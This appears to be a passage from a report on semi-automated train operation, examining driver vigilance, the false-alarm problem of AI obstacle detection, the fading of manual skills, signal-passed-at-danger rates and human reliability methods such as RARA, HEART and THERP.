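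On 1 September that year, a Jubilee line train ran between two stations with ten doorways open, at up to 62 km/h. None of the roughly 30 passengers on board fell out. The driver had been dealing with a door fault, and later said he had "zoned out" and rushed his decisions. RAIB thought the sudden change from low to high workload, tiredness or low blood sugar had probably affected how he coped. Hunter and McDermid call this a microsleep, a lapse into sleep that lasts a few seconds, but the passage they quote from the investigation doesn't mention one.

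Both incidents involved a foreseen hazard. Doors are known to trap passengers, and checking them was a routine part of both drivers' jobs. If drivers can miss a hazard that they have to check for at every station, it is hard to be confident that they will notice one that nobody has told them about. But drivers also make mistakes with doors on trains they drive by hand, and two cases are too few to show how much automation adds to the risk.

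### One real alert in a hundred

An AI lookout might help by watching the track without getting bored and alerting the driver to anything suspicious. Its usefulness depends heavily on how rare obstacles are. Suppose that a train meets one real obstacle every 100,000 km, the system detects 99% of them, and it gives one false alarm every 1,000 km. These figures are invented. Over 100,000 km there will be about 100 false alarms and 0.99 real alerts, so the chance that any given alert is real is

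$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 100} \approx 0.01$$

About one alert in 100 is real because false alarms are 100 times as common as obstacles, even though a train that runs 500 km a day would give a false alarm only every other day.

A driver who covers 50,000 km a year would get about 50 false alarms a year and a real alert every two years. After a few months, the driver would have good reason to expect the next alert to be false, and might look up, see nothing and carry on. Suzuki's imaginary platform attendant made the same mistake by ignoring the sensor when no passenger was visible. Before the 2009 Fort Totten collision in Washington, alarms had similarly become too routine to get much attention.

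A driver cannot reliably check a detection system's warning by looking at the track. A good camera may detect an object 1.5 km away, before the driver can see it, and a train at 160 km/h needs all of that distance to stop. If the driver searches the track for five seconds, the train travels another 220 m. A driver who waits to see the obstacle before braking loses the main advantage of the system.

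Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more obstacles. Suppose this cuts false alarms to one every 10,000 km but raises the number of missed obstacles from one in 100 to five in 100. About one alert in 12 would then be real, so drivers might take alerts more seriously.

Conversely, drivers may trust the system too much when it gives no warning. In the original example, the system misses one obstacle every 10 million km. The same driver would meet a missed obstacle about once in 200 years, and could stop watching the track for an entire career without meeting one. A railway with 1,000 such drivers would have five missed obstacles a year. Drivers' own experience would suggest that relying on the system is safe, even though the railway kept having collisions.

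How much it matters that a driver relies on the detection system depends on what the driver would otherwise have noticed. Suppose that the system alone misses 1 obstacle in 100, and that an attentive driver alone misses 20 in 100, whether or not the system has detected them. Together they would miss 0.2 in 100. If the driver relies on the system and notices only 10% of the obstacles it misses, the combined figure rises to 0.9. The driver then adds almost nothing, but the railway is still much safer than it would be with an attentive driver and no system. The calculation therefore supports installing the system, but not counting the driver as an independent check on it.

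Hunter and McDermid cite research that found this kind of complacency among pilots, who came to rely on an automated system once they had found it dependable. On railways, unforeseen hazards make the problem worse. A detection rate of 99% would come from tests with known kinds of obstacle, and the system might do far worse with something that resembles nothing in its training data. The driver is most needed when the system misses such an obstacle, but it then gives no alert, just as when the track is clear, so the driver cannot tell from the system that anything is wrong.

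### Buttons, sensors and extra work

Railways already use vigilance devices, which require the driver to press a button or pedal regularly and stop the train if the driver doesn't. These protect well against a driver who collapses or falls deeply asleep, but they are much worse at showing whether anybody is watching the track. The person on board EDITA missed the button while wide awake and talking to reporters. It is more dangerous when somebody presses the button on time without taking in what is ahead. The investigators' point about Notting Hill Gate, that people who respond automatically may do so quickly and still pay little attention, suggests that this can happen.

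If a device requires the driver to respond every 30 seconds, a train at 160 km/h can travel 1.3 km between responses. More frequent prompts would shorten that distance but give the driver another repetitive task to perform without thinking.

Sensors that monitor the driver could detect drowsiness earlier and wouldn't require the driver to respond. Bosch and colleagues consider heart-rate variability and blink length the most promising measures, but their results are too weak to base a safety device on, especially since the only significant change was in the opposite direction to the one expected. A camera could also check whether the driver is looking at the track, but not whether they are thinking about what they see. It would also produce false alarms, which drivers might learn to ignore.

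Hunter and McDermid propose giving drivers at GoA2 more varied work, because they think less monotony would be worth some extra stress. They also suggest having the driver accelerate and brake while the equipment only prevents errors, since a driver who has to be in the cab anyway might as well drive. They haven't tested either idea, and they think the most effective solution would be to move to GoA3 as soon as possible. Moving to GoA3 would solve the problem of boredom by removing the driver, who might have noticed hazards that the equipment missed.

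Extra work can easily draw attention away from the track. In the American experiment, participants with cruise control had to keep setting the speed. They knew their speed better than in the other two modes, but they noticed the fewest faults. Cogan and colleagues warn that watching displays or timetables could interfere with watching the track, but they don't expect talking to do so. On that basis, asking a driver to describe the line ahead to a controller would be better than adding another screen.

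Another possibility is to give operators more to find. Airport security systems add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking. Software could similarly add fake obstacles to a remote operator's screen, provided that it blocked any braking command the operator gave in response. This would counter the reluctance that Marinakos and colleagues observed, and managers could see how often each operator notices a test object. But designers would have to choose the fake obstacles, so operators would be practicing on hazards that had already been foreseen.

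For a driver in the cab, the simplest measure may be to drive some trips by hand. This would break up the monotony and help preserve driving skill. But the railway would lose some of the punctuality and capacity it bought the automation for, and the driver would still have to watch the equipment on the other trips.

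## Whether driving skill survives when the train drives itself

A driver who notices a hazard in time still has to respond to it, often by taking over from the equipment and driving by hand. Bainbridge expected people to get worse at this once equipment did the routine work. She may well be right about trains, but driving one takes several skills, which may fade at different rates.

### Five skills and how often drivers use them

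| Skill | How often a driver uses it when driving by hand | What changes at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and train handling | At every stop | Almost no practice |
| Knowledge of the route | All the time, to plan braking | The driver no longer needs it to control the speed |
| Diagnosing faults | Occasionally | Still occasional, but the driver has less feel for how the train normally responds |
| Applying fallback rules | Rarely | Still rare |
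| Communicating under pressure | Rarely, though routine calls are common | Routine calls may become rarer too |

Automation removes most of a driver's practice in braking and using route knowledge. But drivers never had much practice in applying fallback rules, such as those for passing a stop signal with the controller's permission, or in talking a controller through an emergency. If a driver at GoA2 does either of these last two tasks badly, automation may have little to do with it.

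But the skills support one another. Someone who brakes by hand dozens of times a day knows how the train normally responds, and so has a better chance of diagnosing a fault when the train responds differently. Routine calls also give drivers and controllers practice understanding each other. Dutch drivers sometimes ring a controller when they think they can make up a delay, and participants in a simulation for Europe's Rail expected such calls to become less common.

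Drivers lose some practice even before the train drives itself. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, cite an eye-tracking study in which drivers under ETCS watched the display continuously and only glanced at the track. A driver who follows a speed on a screen still practises braking, but has less need to remember what comes after the next bend.

Weak fault diagnosis can lead to a train leaving a station with its doors open, as happened at Warren Street on the London Underground on 11 July 2011. The driver had been struggling to reset the sensitive edge system, which detects anything caught in the doors, and had disabled the interlock that prevents a train from starting with its doors open. He then failed to close them. According to RAIB (2012), he had become increasingly confused, probably in part because a modification had changed how an indicator light worked.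 RAIB also found gaps in his competence that nobody had identified.

This suggests that a driver can do the everyday job well enough to hide a weakness in dealing with faults. It doesn't show that automation eroded this driver's skill, because he may never have had it.

The Jubilee line driver who ran with ten doorways open in 2018 had also been dealing with a door fault. Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2020), lists a recommendation that London Underground equip its drivers to identify unusual faults and respond to them under stress. London Underground also planned a technical change on the Jubilee and Northern lines that would switch off automatic operation once a driver had disabled the door interlock. This would work even if the driver was confused.

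### What Europe's Rail measured

The March 2026 assessment by Europe's Rail that found extra work for Dutch controllers also predicts that drivers will lose skills. The prediction comes from earlier literature, expert discussion and a desk analysis, and nobody tested whether drivers had become less skilled.

According to the literature review, speed control and route knowledge are the skills most obviously at risk, but decision-making in critical situations could suffer too. The review also notes that if only a few trains can run automatically, drivers trained for GoA2 may spend most of their time driving by hand and forget how to use the automation.

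For the desk analysis, a researcher rode with the crew of an X52 Regina passenger train on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden and observed their work. Drivers then checked the description of how they operate the train today. The analysis sets out what GoA2 would change in each task, based on European operating principles and earlier research.

At present the driver keeps close to the permitted speed by alternately accelerating and coasting. When crushed leaves make the rails slippery, the driver accelerates more gently and brakes earlier. At GoA2 the equipment would do all of this and limit the braking force when grip was poor. The driver would still have to take over after a fault or on stretches of line without automatic operation. If the driver didn't, the train would apply its emergency brakes.

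The driver would therefore make fewer decisions, but more of them would be critical to safety. The Swedish researchers infer that loss of skill, slower reactions and too much trust in the equipment could make errors more likely. The inference is sensible, but a list of tasks can show only that drivers would lose practice, not how much skill they would lose as a result. The researchers recommend checking their results through expert workshops or field observations.

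The Dutch part of the assessment did involve an experiment, held in Utrecht with 7 drivers, 13 traffic controllers and 6 network controllers in a simulation of the line between Hoofddorp and Weesp. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, while network controllers reroute, replan or cancel trains over a wider area. Each team worked first with today's trains and then with every train at GoA2. In one scenario, several trains were 6 to 10 minutes late. In the other, a police intervention held a train at Schiphol Airport and a set of points failed elsewhere.

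After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale. The table gives the averages.

| | Delays, today's trains | Delays, GoA2 | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

For the controllers, the increase was statistically significant overall and in the delay scenario, but not in the disruption scenario. Participants' trust in automation also fell, from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. All participants worked with the GoA2 trains second and said the scenarios were easier because they already knew them, so the experiment may underestimate the extra work. But software faults and unfamiliar workstations may have added to that work.

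These measurements don't show how skilled the drivers were. The researchers had intended to record how well each person performed, but left those data out because technical problems interrupted some runs. They also couldn't simulate an accident or emergency. The drivers spent only about an hour at GoA2, which is far too short for their braking skills to fade.

In the debriefing, drivers named skill loss as a risk of GoA2, along with boredom and reduced attention. In a separate ranking of what matters in the move to automation, drivers put changes to their role, including deskilling, fourth, after the pace at which the new signalling spreads across the country, a system that works well and sufficient training. These opinions are useful but are still predictions, and the ranking used answers from only five drivers. The drivers in the simulation were all test drivers who had tried GoA2 before.

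### Ratings of the future driver's job

Researchers at DLR have tried to work out which abilities drivers will need at GoA2. Brandenburger, Hörmann and colleagues analysed the job in *Tasks, skills, and competencies of future high speed train drivers* (2016), and Brandenburger and Naumann presented ratings from 21 participants in *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills* (2018). Participants rated dependability highest, at 6.43 on a seven-point scale. Control precision and reaction time both scored 5.57, and problem sensitivity, the ability to tell that something is wrong, scored 5.43.

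The participants thus expected a driver at GoA2 to need manual skill as well as good judgement. In a later DLR job analysis, Goerke (2024) found that movement skills were rated lower than perceptual, mental and social skills, but were still rated important. The ratings for high-speed drivers and remote operators did not differ significantly in any of these four areas, so moving the operator to a control centre may not remove the problem of maintaining skills.

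In their talk *The Human Factor in Grades of Automation Level 2*, Bosch and Naumann (2025) recommended compulsory manual driving, more communication and simulator training in disruptions. Brandenburger and Naumann had proposed much the same in 2018. The talk draws on task analyses and on simulator studies of monotony, workload, fatigue and awareness. This evidence gives good reason to worry that drivers will lose skill, but it doesn't show how quickly skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

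A direct test would measure the same drivers' skills before their line switched to automatic operation and again, say, six months and two years later. It would also follow drivers on a similar line that had not switched, since skills can change for other reasons. Neither Europe's Rail nor DLR reports such a test. This is surprising, because metros have had automatic lines for decades and could supply plenty of drivers.

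The same is true outside railways. In *Competence Retention for Non-Routine-Situations in Digital Working Environments (Condition)*, Conein writes that nobody had studied the problem empirically in process industries before her project on chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Aviation has better evidence. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. The researchers tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in three phases of flight and with three levels of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded the percentage of tasks in which pilots made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

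The researchers could remove the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, pilots worked the controls but followed instructions from a computer called the flight director. With the flight director off too, they had to work out from their instruments what to do. With everything off, they also had to remember where they were and where they should be going.

Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping a picture of their position in mind without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this picture is "flat-out intellectual work". Research since the 1970s has also indicated that pilots retain well-learned movements much longer than procedures and calculations.

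If a train's automatic operation fails but ETCS still works, the driver brakes by hand and follows the speed on the screen, roughly as a pilot follows the flight director. If ETCS fails as well, the driver has to rely on the speedometer, the controller's instructions and knowledge of the route. The results for pilots suggest that drivers would cope better with losing only automatic operation than with losing both systems.

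They also suggest that automation threatens operators' judgement more than their braking skill. An operator who meets an unforeseen hazard has to work out what is happening and keep revising that assessment, and the pilots had trouble with this kind of thinking. An operator could therefore pass a braking test after years of automated running and still make bad decisions in an emergency.

The comparison with pilots is uncertain. The researchers tested pilots who already used automation and did not test the same people before they started using it, so some may never have been good at the mental tasks. Unlike a plane, a train can usually stop while the driver looks up a rule or calls the controller, which makes a poor memory for procedures less dangerous on a railway. But drivers brake on slippery rails partly by feel, and pilots' skill at steady flying may not be a good guide to how long that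 ability lasts.

The results also concern people who had already learned to fly by hand. A recruit who starts at GoA2 may never fully acquire the skill that a driver with ten years on an ordinary line brings to it. Problems could therefore be few in the first years of automation and increase as experienced drivers retire. Europe's Rail advises designing new systems so that people who have never used the old ones can perform just as well. This is sound advice, but it is easier to apply to screens and buttons than to a skill such as braking on wet leaves.

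### Driving by hand on Sundays

The obvious remedy is to have drivers practise driving by hand. The rail union RMT's *Retention of manual handling / operation skills on Automatic lines* reports that London Underground's directors agreed to let drivers on all automatic lines drive by hand regularly. Only the Central line had such an arrangement at the time. "Regularly" could mean every week or twice a year, so we can't tell from the agreement how much practice drivers get.

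In *manual driving on automated lines*, a thread on an online forum about the Underground, one contributor says that all the lines have guidelines on when and where to drive by hand, normally on Sundays, and that the main drawbacks are lost time and a possible increase in errors. A forum post is weak evidence of an operator's rules, but Sundays would be a natural choice, since a slower train usually causes less trouble when the line is quiet.

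Sunday practice would still leave drivers short of experience in difficult conditions. Suppose that a driver works four shifts a week, including one Sunday in three, and that leaves make the rails slippery for eight weeks each autumn. These figures are invented. A driver who always drives by hand would have 32 shifts of practice on slippery rails each year, while one who does so only on Sundays would have

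$$\frac{8}{3} \approx 2.7$$

If the equipment fails on a weekday in November, the driver will have to take over in heavier traffic than on any practice day.

Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich recommend alternating between automatic and manual driving within each shift, which would give drivers much more practice, in all weathers and at busy times. Europe's Rail also mentions a simulator study by the Dutch operator NS, which suggested that railways might have to limit automatic driving to set periods. But more manual driving would reduce punctuality and capacity, and five of the seven drivers in the Dutch simulation accepted that automatic operation might have to become compulsory, at least in some areas, to justify its cost.

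The extra risk of errors is a weaker objection to manual practice. Train protection stays on during manual driving, so a practice trip is a trip at GoA1, which is how many railways run all the time. The risk is greatest for drivers whose skills have faded because they seldom practise, which is a reason to practise more often.

Manual driving is also limited as practice, because a driver who follows the speed on an ETCS screen mainly exercises manual skills, which are the ones pilots retained best. Drivers might maintain their mental skills by deciding where they would start braking while the train drives itself, then comparing their choice with what the equipment does. Several of the Dutch drivers wanted the display to show when the system would brake so that they could supervise it. The same information could let them practise their judgement at every station without losing any time. Casner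 and colleagues think that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight, which gives some support for this kind of practice, but nobody appears to have tried it on trains.

### Simulators and other duties

Drivers can't practise most failures with passengers on board, so they have to rehearse them in a simulator. Brandenburger and Naumann recommend frequent sessions that cover both manual driving and disruptions. They also recommend regular staff meetings to discuss videos or logs of real disruptions, with the names removed. The table compares these measures with manual driving and with rotation between duties.

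| Measure | What it practises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand in service | Braking, feel for the train | Most faults |
| Simulator sessions | Diagnosis, fallback rules, urgent calls | Some of the feel, and real surprise |
| Discussing real disruptions | Understanding how trouble develops | Acting under time pressure |
| Rotation to other railway duties | Communication, knowledge of the traffic | Usually braking |

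Rotation matters most for remote operators, who may have nothing to drive for long periods. Naumann and Dreßler (2025), in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, warn that operators who only monitor could become bored and lose skills. They suggest an on-call job in which the operator does other railway work until an alarm calls them to a train. This should keep operators busy, but work such as planning routes doesn't teach them to stop a train using delayed video. It would be better if the other work included driving. Funke and colleagues want remote drivers to handle yard and depot movements, which would give them regular practice at the control desk, though only at low speed.

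Naumann and Dreßler also describe a "train attendant plus", who looks after the passengers and can drive the train from a tablet if the automation fails. This keeps someone on board who can take over, without the railway paying for a full-time driver. But an attendant who drives only when the automation fails would have even less practice than a driver at GoA2. Without regular scheduled driving, it would be unwise to expect the attendant to do much more than move the train slowly to a safe place.

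Training also takes staff away from running trains. According to RailStaff, London Underground had to teach about 1,000 people to use automatic operation on one group of lines. The training took four days per driver, and 16 could be trained a week. At that rate, training everyone takes more than a year, so an annual refresher course of the same length for everyone would need more training places than that programme had.

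### Practising for something nobody has imagined

Trainers can only set up situations that somebody has thought of, so they cannot train operators for a hazard that nobody foresaw. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, observes that soldiers must also stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. But the army knows what those tasks are and can train soldiers for them.

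A longer list of exercises would not solve the problem either. Even if somebody managed to write down the 2,000 rare hazards from the earlier example, a driver who rehearsed five of them in each of two simulator sessions a year would need 200 years to get through the list.

The best reply is that drivers don't need to rehearse each hazard. The Cambrian driver could question what his screen showed without knowing about the software fault behind it, and many other faults would call for the same response. Simulator exercises could therefore present a screen that doesn't match the track, with a different cause each time, so that drivers learned to question the screen instead of memorising one fault.

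Such practice could teach a few general habits, like comparing two sources of information, slowing down when in doubt and telling the controller early. Slowing down would be wrong in a tunnel fire, though. Trainers can include some such exceptions, but again only those they can think of.

A railway could test whether varied practice works without much difficulty. It could give one group of drivers repeated practice with a few standard faults and another group the same number of hours with faults that kept changing, then test both groups on a fault that neither had seen. The researchers would have to know about that fault beforehand, so even a good result would be indirect evidence about hazards that nobody has foreseen, though still much better evidence than railways have now.

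## How often human decisions are right in unfamiliar situations

Train drivers rarely fail at tasks they practise every day. In Britain, about one in every 43,000 approaches to a red signal ends with the driver passing it without authority, which the industry calls a signal passed at danger (SPAD). Harrison, Stow and colleagues made this estimate in *At the limit* (2022). They also studied how well drivers control their speed towards buffer stops, and concluded that drivers are approaching the accepted limits of human performance. Hyatt and Mcculloch cite the figure in *Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting* and infer that further improvement will have to come mainly from changes to the system.

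Hyatt and Mcculloch apply the figure to train drivers in general, but Hunter and colleagues apply it to passenger trains. According to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*, passenger trains have the lowest SPAD rate per red signal approached and freight trains the highest. If the figure is an average for all trains, drivers of passenger trains do better than one in 43,000.

### Counting the times nothing went wrong

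Britain has 250 to 300 signals passed at danger (SPADs) a year, but it is much harder to count the occasions on which one could have happened. Distance travelled is a poor substitute for that count, since freight trains meet 2.3 times as many red signals per mile as passenger trains.

Harrison and colleagues used a tool that processes signalling data every day. Zhao, Stow and Harrison explain in *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data* that the data show when a train enters and leaves each section of track and when the signal at the end changes, but not how fast the train is going. Many signals are red when a train enters the section but clear before the train reaches them. The tool has to exclude these because the driver never had to stop.

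The researchers therefore estimated each train's speed and assumed that it would brake at about 0.29 m/s². At that rate, a train that enters at 60 km/h needs at least 57 seconds to stop. If the signal cleared after 40 seconds, the train must still have been moving, so the researchers excluded it.

In data from 2014 and 2015, about 5% of trains approaching a signal stopped at red. The sample was 74 million approaches according to the paper's main text, but 94 million according to its abstract. The method correctly classified all 118 signals that observers logged from the cab, as well as 35 stops from trains' own recorders. But 38% of the possible red approaches lacked the data for the speed calculation, so the researchers sorted these with a cruder rule, which agreed with the full method 84% of the time. *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals* (Zhao, Stow and Harrison,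 2016) reports a figure of 3.3% from an earlier version of the method, tried in seven signalling areas. The data also cover only about half of British train movements, according to Rail Technical Strategy's *Data fusion tells us the number of signals approached at red*.

The true rate could thus easily be one in 30,000 or one in 60,000. It is hard to imagine the estimate being so far off that the true rate is one in 4,000, so drivers are very good at this.

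They also have a lot of help. A yellow signal normally warns them that a red one may follow, they know where the signals are, and they have stopped at thousands of them. Drivers do worse when a signal is badly designed. The driver in the 1989 Purley accident was convicted but later acquitted after evidence emerged of four earlier SPADs at the same signal.

Most SPADs are also minor. Of the 293 in 2013/14, the industry rated only 16 as potentially severe. Roughly 300 trains a year still pass stop signals, according to Monk in *Silent strain, visible risk*, so the railway professionals whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed were too optimistic when they suggested that the risk was solved.

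### From a task to an error rate

Engineers often need an error rate for a task that nobody has counted. Human reliability analysis is a way to estimate one. The analyst does three things:

1. Define the task and what counts as failing at it.
2. Decide which general type of task it is, and look up the base error probability for that type.
3. List the conditions that make errors more likely, judge how strongly each one applies, and raise the probability accordingly.

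The main railway version is Railway Action Reliability Assessment (RARA), which RSSB developed in 2012 and Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2013) presented in *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification*. Ciani, Guidi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, describe how it works. It has eight types of task, which fall into three groups: skilled and largely automatic actions, actions that follow rules, and thinking outside procedures. It also has 27 conditions, each with a maximum effect $M$. The analyst picks a proportion $a$ between 0.1 and 1 for how far the condition applies. If $P_0$ is the base probability, then with one condition

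$$P = P_0 \times \left[(M - 1) \times a + 1\right]$$

and each further condition adds another factor in square brackets.

For one type of task, RARA gives a base error probability between 0.2% and 0.4%. Suppose an analyst takes 0.3% and thinks the operator will be short of time to detect and correct a mistake, a condition that can multiply the probability by up to 11. If the analyst sets the proportion of this effect that applies at 0.5, the multiplier is 6 and the error probability becomes 1.8%. Other analysts could follow the method just as correctly and get 0.6% by setting the proportion at 0.1, or 3.3% by setting it at 1.

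Ciani and colleagues want to reduce this subjectivity by letting analysts choose verbal labels, such as "low" or "medium", which a computer converts into ranges. Their results agree well with RARA's, but both methods use RARA's base probabilities, so the agreement doesn't show that those probabilities are right.

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) ranks human reliability analysis as the least realistic source of error rates, behind simulators, field experiments and safety records. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at Germany's state centre for rail research, complain that railway operators don't willingly publish their safety records, which would be the most realistic source.

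### The figure for a totally unfamiliar task

RARA adapts HEART, a method that the British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The HEART category with the highest error probability is a totally unfamiliar task, performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. The base error probability usually quoted for it is 0.55, with a range of 0.35 to 0.97.

Dividing the HEART value of 0.55 by the SPAD rate of one in 43,000 gives about 24,000, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more likely people are to fail in an unfamiliar situation, because the two figures have different origins. Harrison and colleagues estimated the SPAD rate from real trains at real signals. The HEART value is a generic one for a class of task so broad that it could include both a driver with a fire in a tunnel and a plant operator facing an unknown alarm. Nobody obtained it by observing how often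 operators fail when they face unforeseen hazards.

An analyst also has to decide which tasks count as totally unfamiliar. The fault on the Cambrian lines was new to everyone, but the driver found it by querying a speed on his screen, which is close to ordinary work. An analyst could class that as a totally unfamiliar task or as a routine check. If the routine check has a base probability of 0.3%, the choice changes the result by a factor of about 180, far more than any later adjustment is likely to.

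The arithmetic also fails at this end of the scale, where it can give probabilities above 1. If an analyst judges that time pressure has only 0.1 of its full effect, the error probability doubles from 0.55 to 1.1. The analyst should leave time pressure out because it is already part of the category's description, but any other condition that doubles the figure would give the same result.

Given the HEART value, designers who plan to rely on someone improvising at speed should still assume that the person may well fail. But the value isn't evidence that operators fail to handle unforeseen hazards more often than not.

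### Why there may never be a measured rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions, but for unforeseen hazards it is hard to say what counts as an occasion. On the Cambrian lines, four drivers passed before anyone knew about the fault, and one of them reported it. The success rate is 25% if each driver counts as an occasion, and 100% if each hazard does, because there was only one and someone eventually caught it. If success means catching the fault before any train runs too fast through a restriction, the rate is zero.

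Even with an agreed definition, there would be too few cases. If operators dealt correctly with $n$ hazards in a row, a railway could be 95% confident that their failure rate was below $p$ only if

$$(1 - p)^n \leq 0.05$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1%, $n$ has to be 299. In the earlier example, 2,000 rare kinds of hazard produced two cases a year on the whole network, so 299 cases without a failure would take about 150 years. By then the railway would have replaced its trains, rules and all its staff several times. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 cases, or about 15 years, but few railways would accept a safeguard that might fail one time in 10.

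Experiments can supply cases faster, but, as with the training test proposed earlier, researchers have to think of each hazard first.

An error rate is hard to get even for foreseen hazards. The German simulator studies with orange and brown cubes produced 711 recorded reactions. Tagiew and Balaji describe the data in detail but say that neither the project's report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. The studies planned 17 cubes for each of the 18 drivers in Berlin and 18 for each of the 25 at DLR, so there should have been 756 reactions. The 45 missing reactions put a rough upper limit of 6% on the share of cubes that drivers missed. The true share is probably lower, because some of the gaps look like whole runs that failed or that the researchers discarded.

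### A right decision is only part of a rescue

Even if somebody did find out how often operators choose the right response, that would cover only one of the steps in a rescue. Say that an operator notices 90% of hazards, chooses rightly for 80% of those, and carries out 70% of the right choices in time. These figures are for illustration only. The chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

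or about half. Out of 1,000 hazards, this is what would happen:

| Outcome | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Operator doesn't notice | 100 |
| Notices, but chooses the wrong response | 180 |
| Chooses rightly, but acts too late | 216 |
| Prevents the accident | 504 |

Perfect judgement would raise the operator's success rate only to 63%. Having enough time to carry out 90% of the right choices would instead raise it to about 65%, and people with more time probably choose better as well. A lower speed limit, which gives operators more time, could therefore improve the success rate more than a great deal of training.

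A railway can't safely take the three percentages from separate studies, because hazards that are easy to notice may also be easy to understand. If a new alarm alerts operators to the 10% of hazards they had been missing, those may be the more confusing ones, and the share of right choices could fall below 80%.

### Two people looking at the same screen

Railways often have a second person check the work of the first. If each fails one time in 10 and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 100. But two people in the same control room have had similar training, look at the same displays and may each assume that the other is being careful, so when one misses something, the other is more likely to miss it too.

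In THERP, a human reliability method from the nuclear industry, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between two people, and a formula gives the chance that the second fails once the first has failed. The table uses an assumed failure rate of one in 10 for each person alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails too | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1 time in 100 |
| Low | 0.145 | 1 in 69 |
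| Moderate | 0.23 | 1 in 44 |
| High | 0.55 | 1 in 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 10 |

For high dependence, the formula is $(1 + p)/2$, where $p$ is the second person's usual chance of failing:

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 + 0.1}{2} = 0.055$$

(The second factor equals HEART's 0.55 by coincidence.) Under this rule, the second person can at most halve the failures, however good they are. If each person failed only one time in 100, both would fail together once in 10,000 times if their checks were independent, but about once in 200 times if the checks were highly dependent.

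These rules are conventions that nobody derived from railway staff, but they show how much assuming independence can understate the number of missed obstacles. The earlier calculation for a driver and an AI lookout assumed that the driver was no more likely to miss an obstacle if the AI had missed it, and gave 0.2 obstacles in 100 missed by both. In fog, the same obstacle may be hard for both to see. Under the high-dependence rule, both would miss 0.6 in 100, three times as many.

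On the Cambrian lines, a second controller would have looked at the same false display and passed the check whenever the first one did. The driver was a better check because he could see the line as well as a screen. A railway that wants a second opinion should therefore get it from somebody with a different source of information. But when a hazard is unforeseen, people may find out what the two sources have in common only after both have failed.

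### Rescues that nobody records

Researchers who study how people adapt to trouble think that error rates give the wrong picture. Erik Hollnagel has long argued that safety work concentrates on the few occasions when things go wrong and neglects the much larger number when they go right because people adjusted what they were doing. A driver who slows down because a crowded platform looks dangerous may well prevent a death, but the only trace is a 20-second delay.

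The imaginary 1,000 hazards show how large this effect could be. An investigator who studied only the accidents would see 496 cases. The operator noticed the hazard in 396 of them and made a wrong choice in 180 of those 396, or 45%. But the operator noticed 900 hazards in all and chose wrongly in only 20% of them, so leaving out the rescues more than doubles the apparent rate of wrong choices.

Some of the real data that Tagiew and Balaji collected has a similar bias. Japanese accident statistics leave out drivers who saw fallen rocks early enough to stop. In those statistics, drivers first saw the rocks at a median distance of 30 m, and never at more than 100 m, while a train needs about 200 m to stop from 60 km/h. In German field experiments, which did not select for accidents, drivers saw a person at 240 m and a car at 300 m by day.

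Hollnagel's objection is much weaker against the SPAD estimate, because Zhao and colleagues' method counts every approach to a red signal, including the millions in which the train stopped before it. A computer can recognise these approaches without help. But no computer record exists of the occasions when a driver thought something looked odd, so those cannot be counted in the same way.

Missing records can also make operators look more reliable than they are. If a driver passes a hazard without noticing it and nothing happens, nobody records that either. Nobody would have recorded the first three drivers' silence on the Cambrian lines if the fourth had also said nothing. It is fair to say that accident files exaggerate how often people decide wrongly, but a full count might still not show that people are reliable.

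The closest thing to a count of accidents prevented by drivers is an analysis of accident data from an unnamed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Tagiew and Balaji report that it found drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%, and only about 12% in all conditions. These low figures are weak evidence about judgement in unfamiliar situations, because even a driver who decides perfectly will hit a lorry that appears too close to stop for, and designers have already foreseen obstacles on the track. The true shares are higher if some drivers who stopped in time reported nothing.

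### What a better count would need

Since 2021, British train companies have recorded the causes of SPADs in a national system, using ten categories for factors in the job and the organisation, according to Monk. Hyatt and Mcculloch discuss applying the same framework to speeding trains and trespass, which are also things that go wrong. A railway could use a similar form to record every occasion when an operator braked, slowed down or called a controller because something seemed wrong.

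Drivers' own reports would not be enough. Some drivers will exaggerate, and others will keep quiet because reporting a rescue means admitting to an earlier mistake. Data recorders could pick out every unexplained brake application, and somebody could ask the driver about it that week, while the memory is fresh. Forward-facing video would help show whether there was a real hazard or only a shadow.

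That would capture the interventions but not the hazards that operators missed. To find those, investigators would have to count the trains that had already passed each problem found through an inspection or a maintenance log. The count of 47 trains over the broken rail at Adamuz is an example. In each case they would also need to check the hazard list the designers had before the event, since almost any hazard looks foreseeable afterwards.

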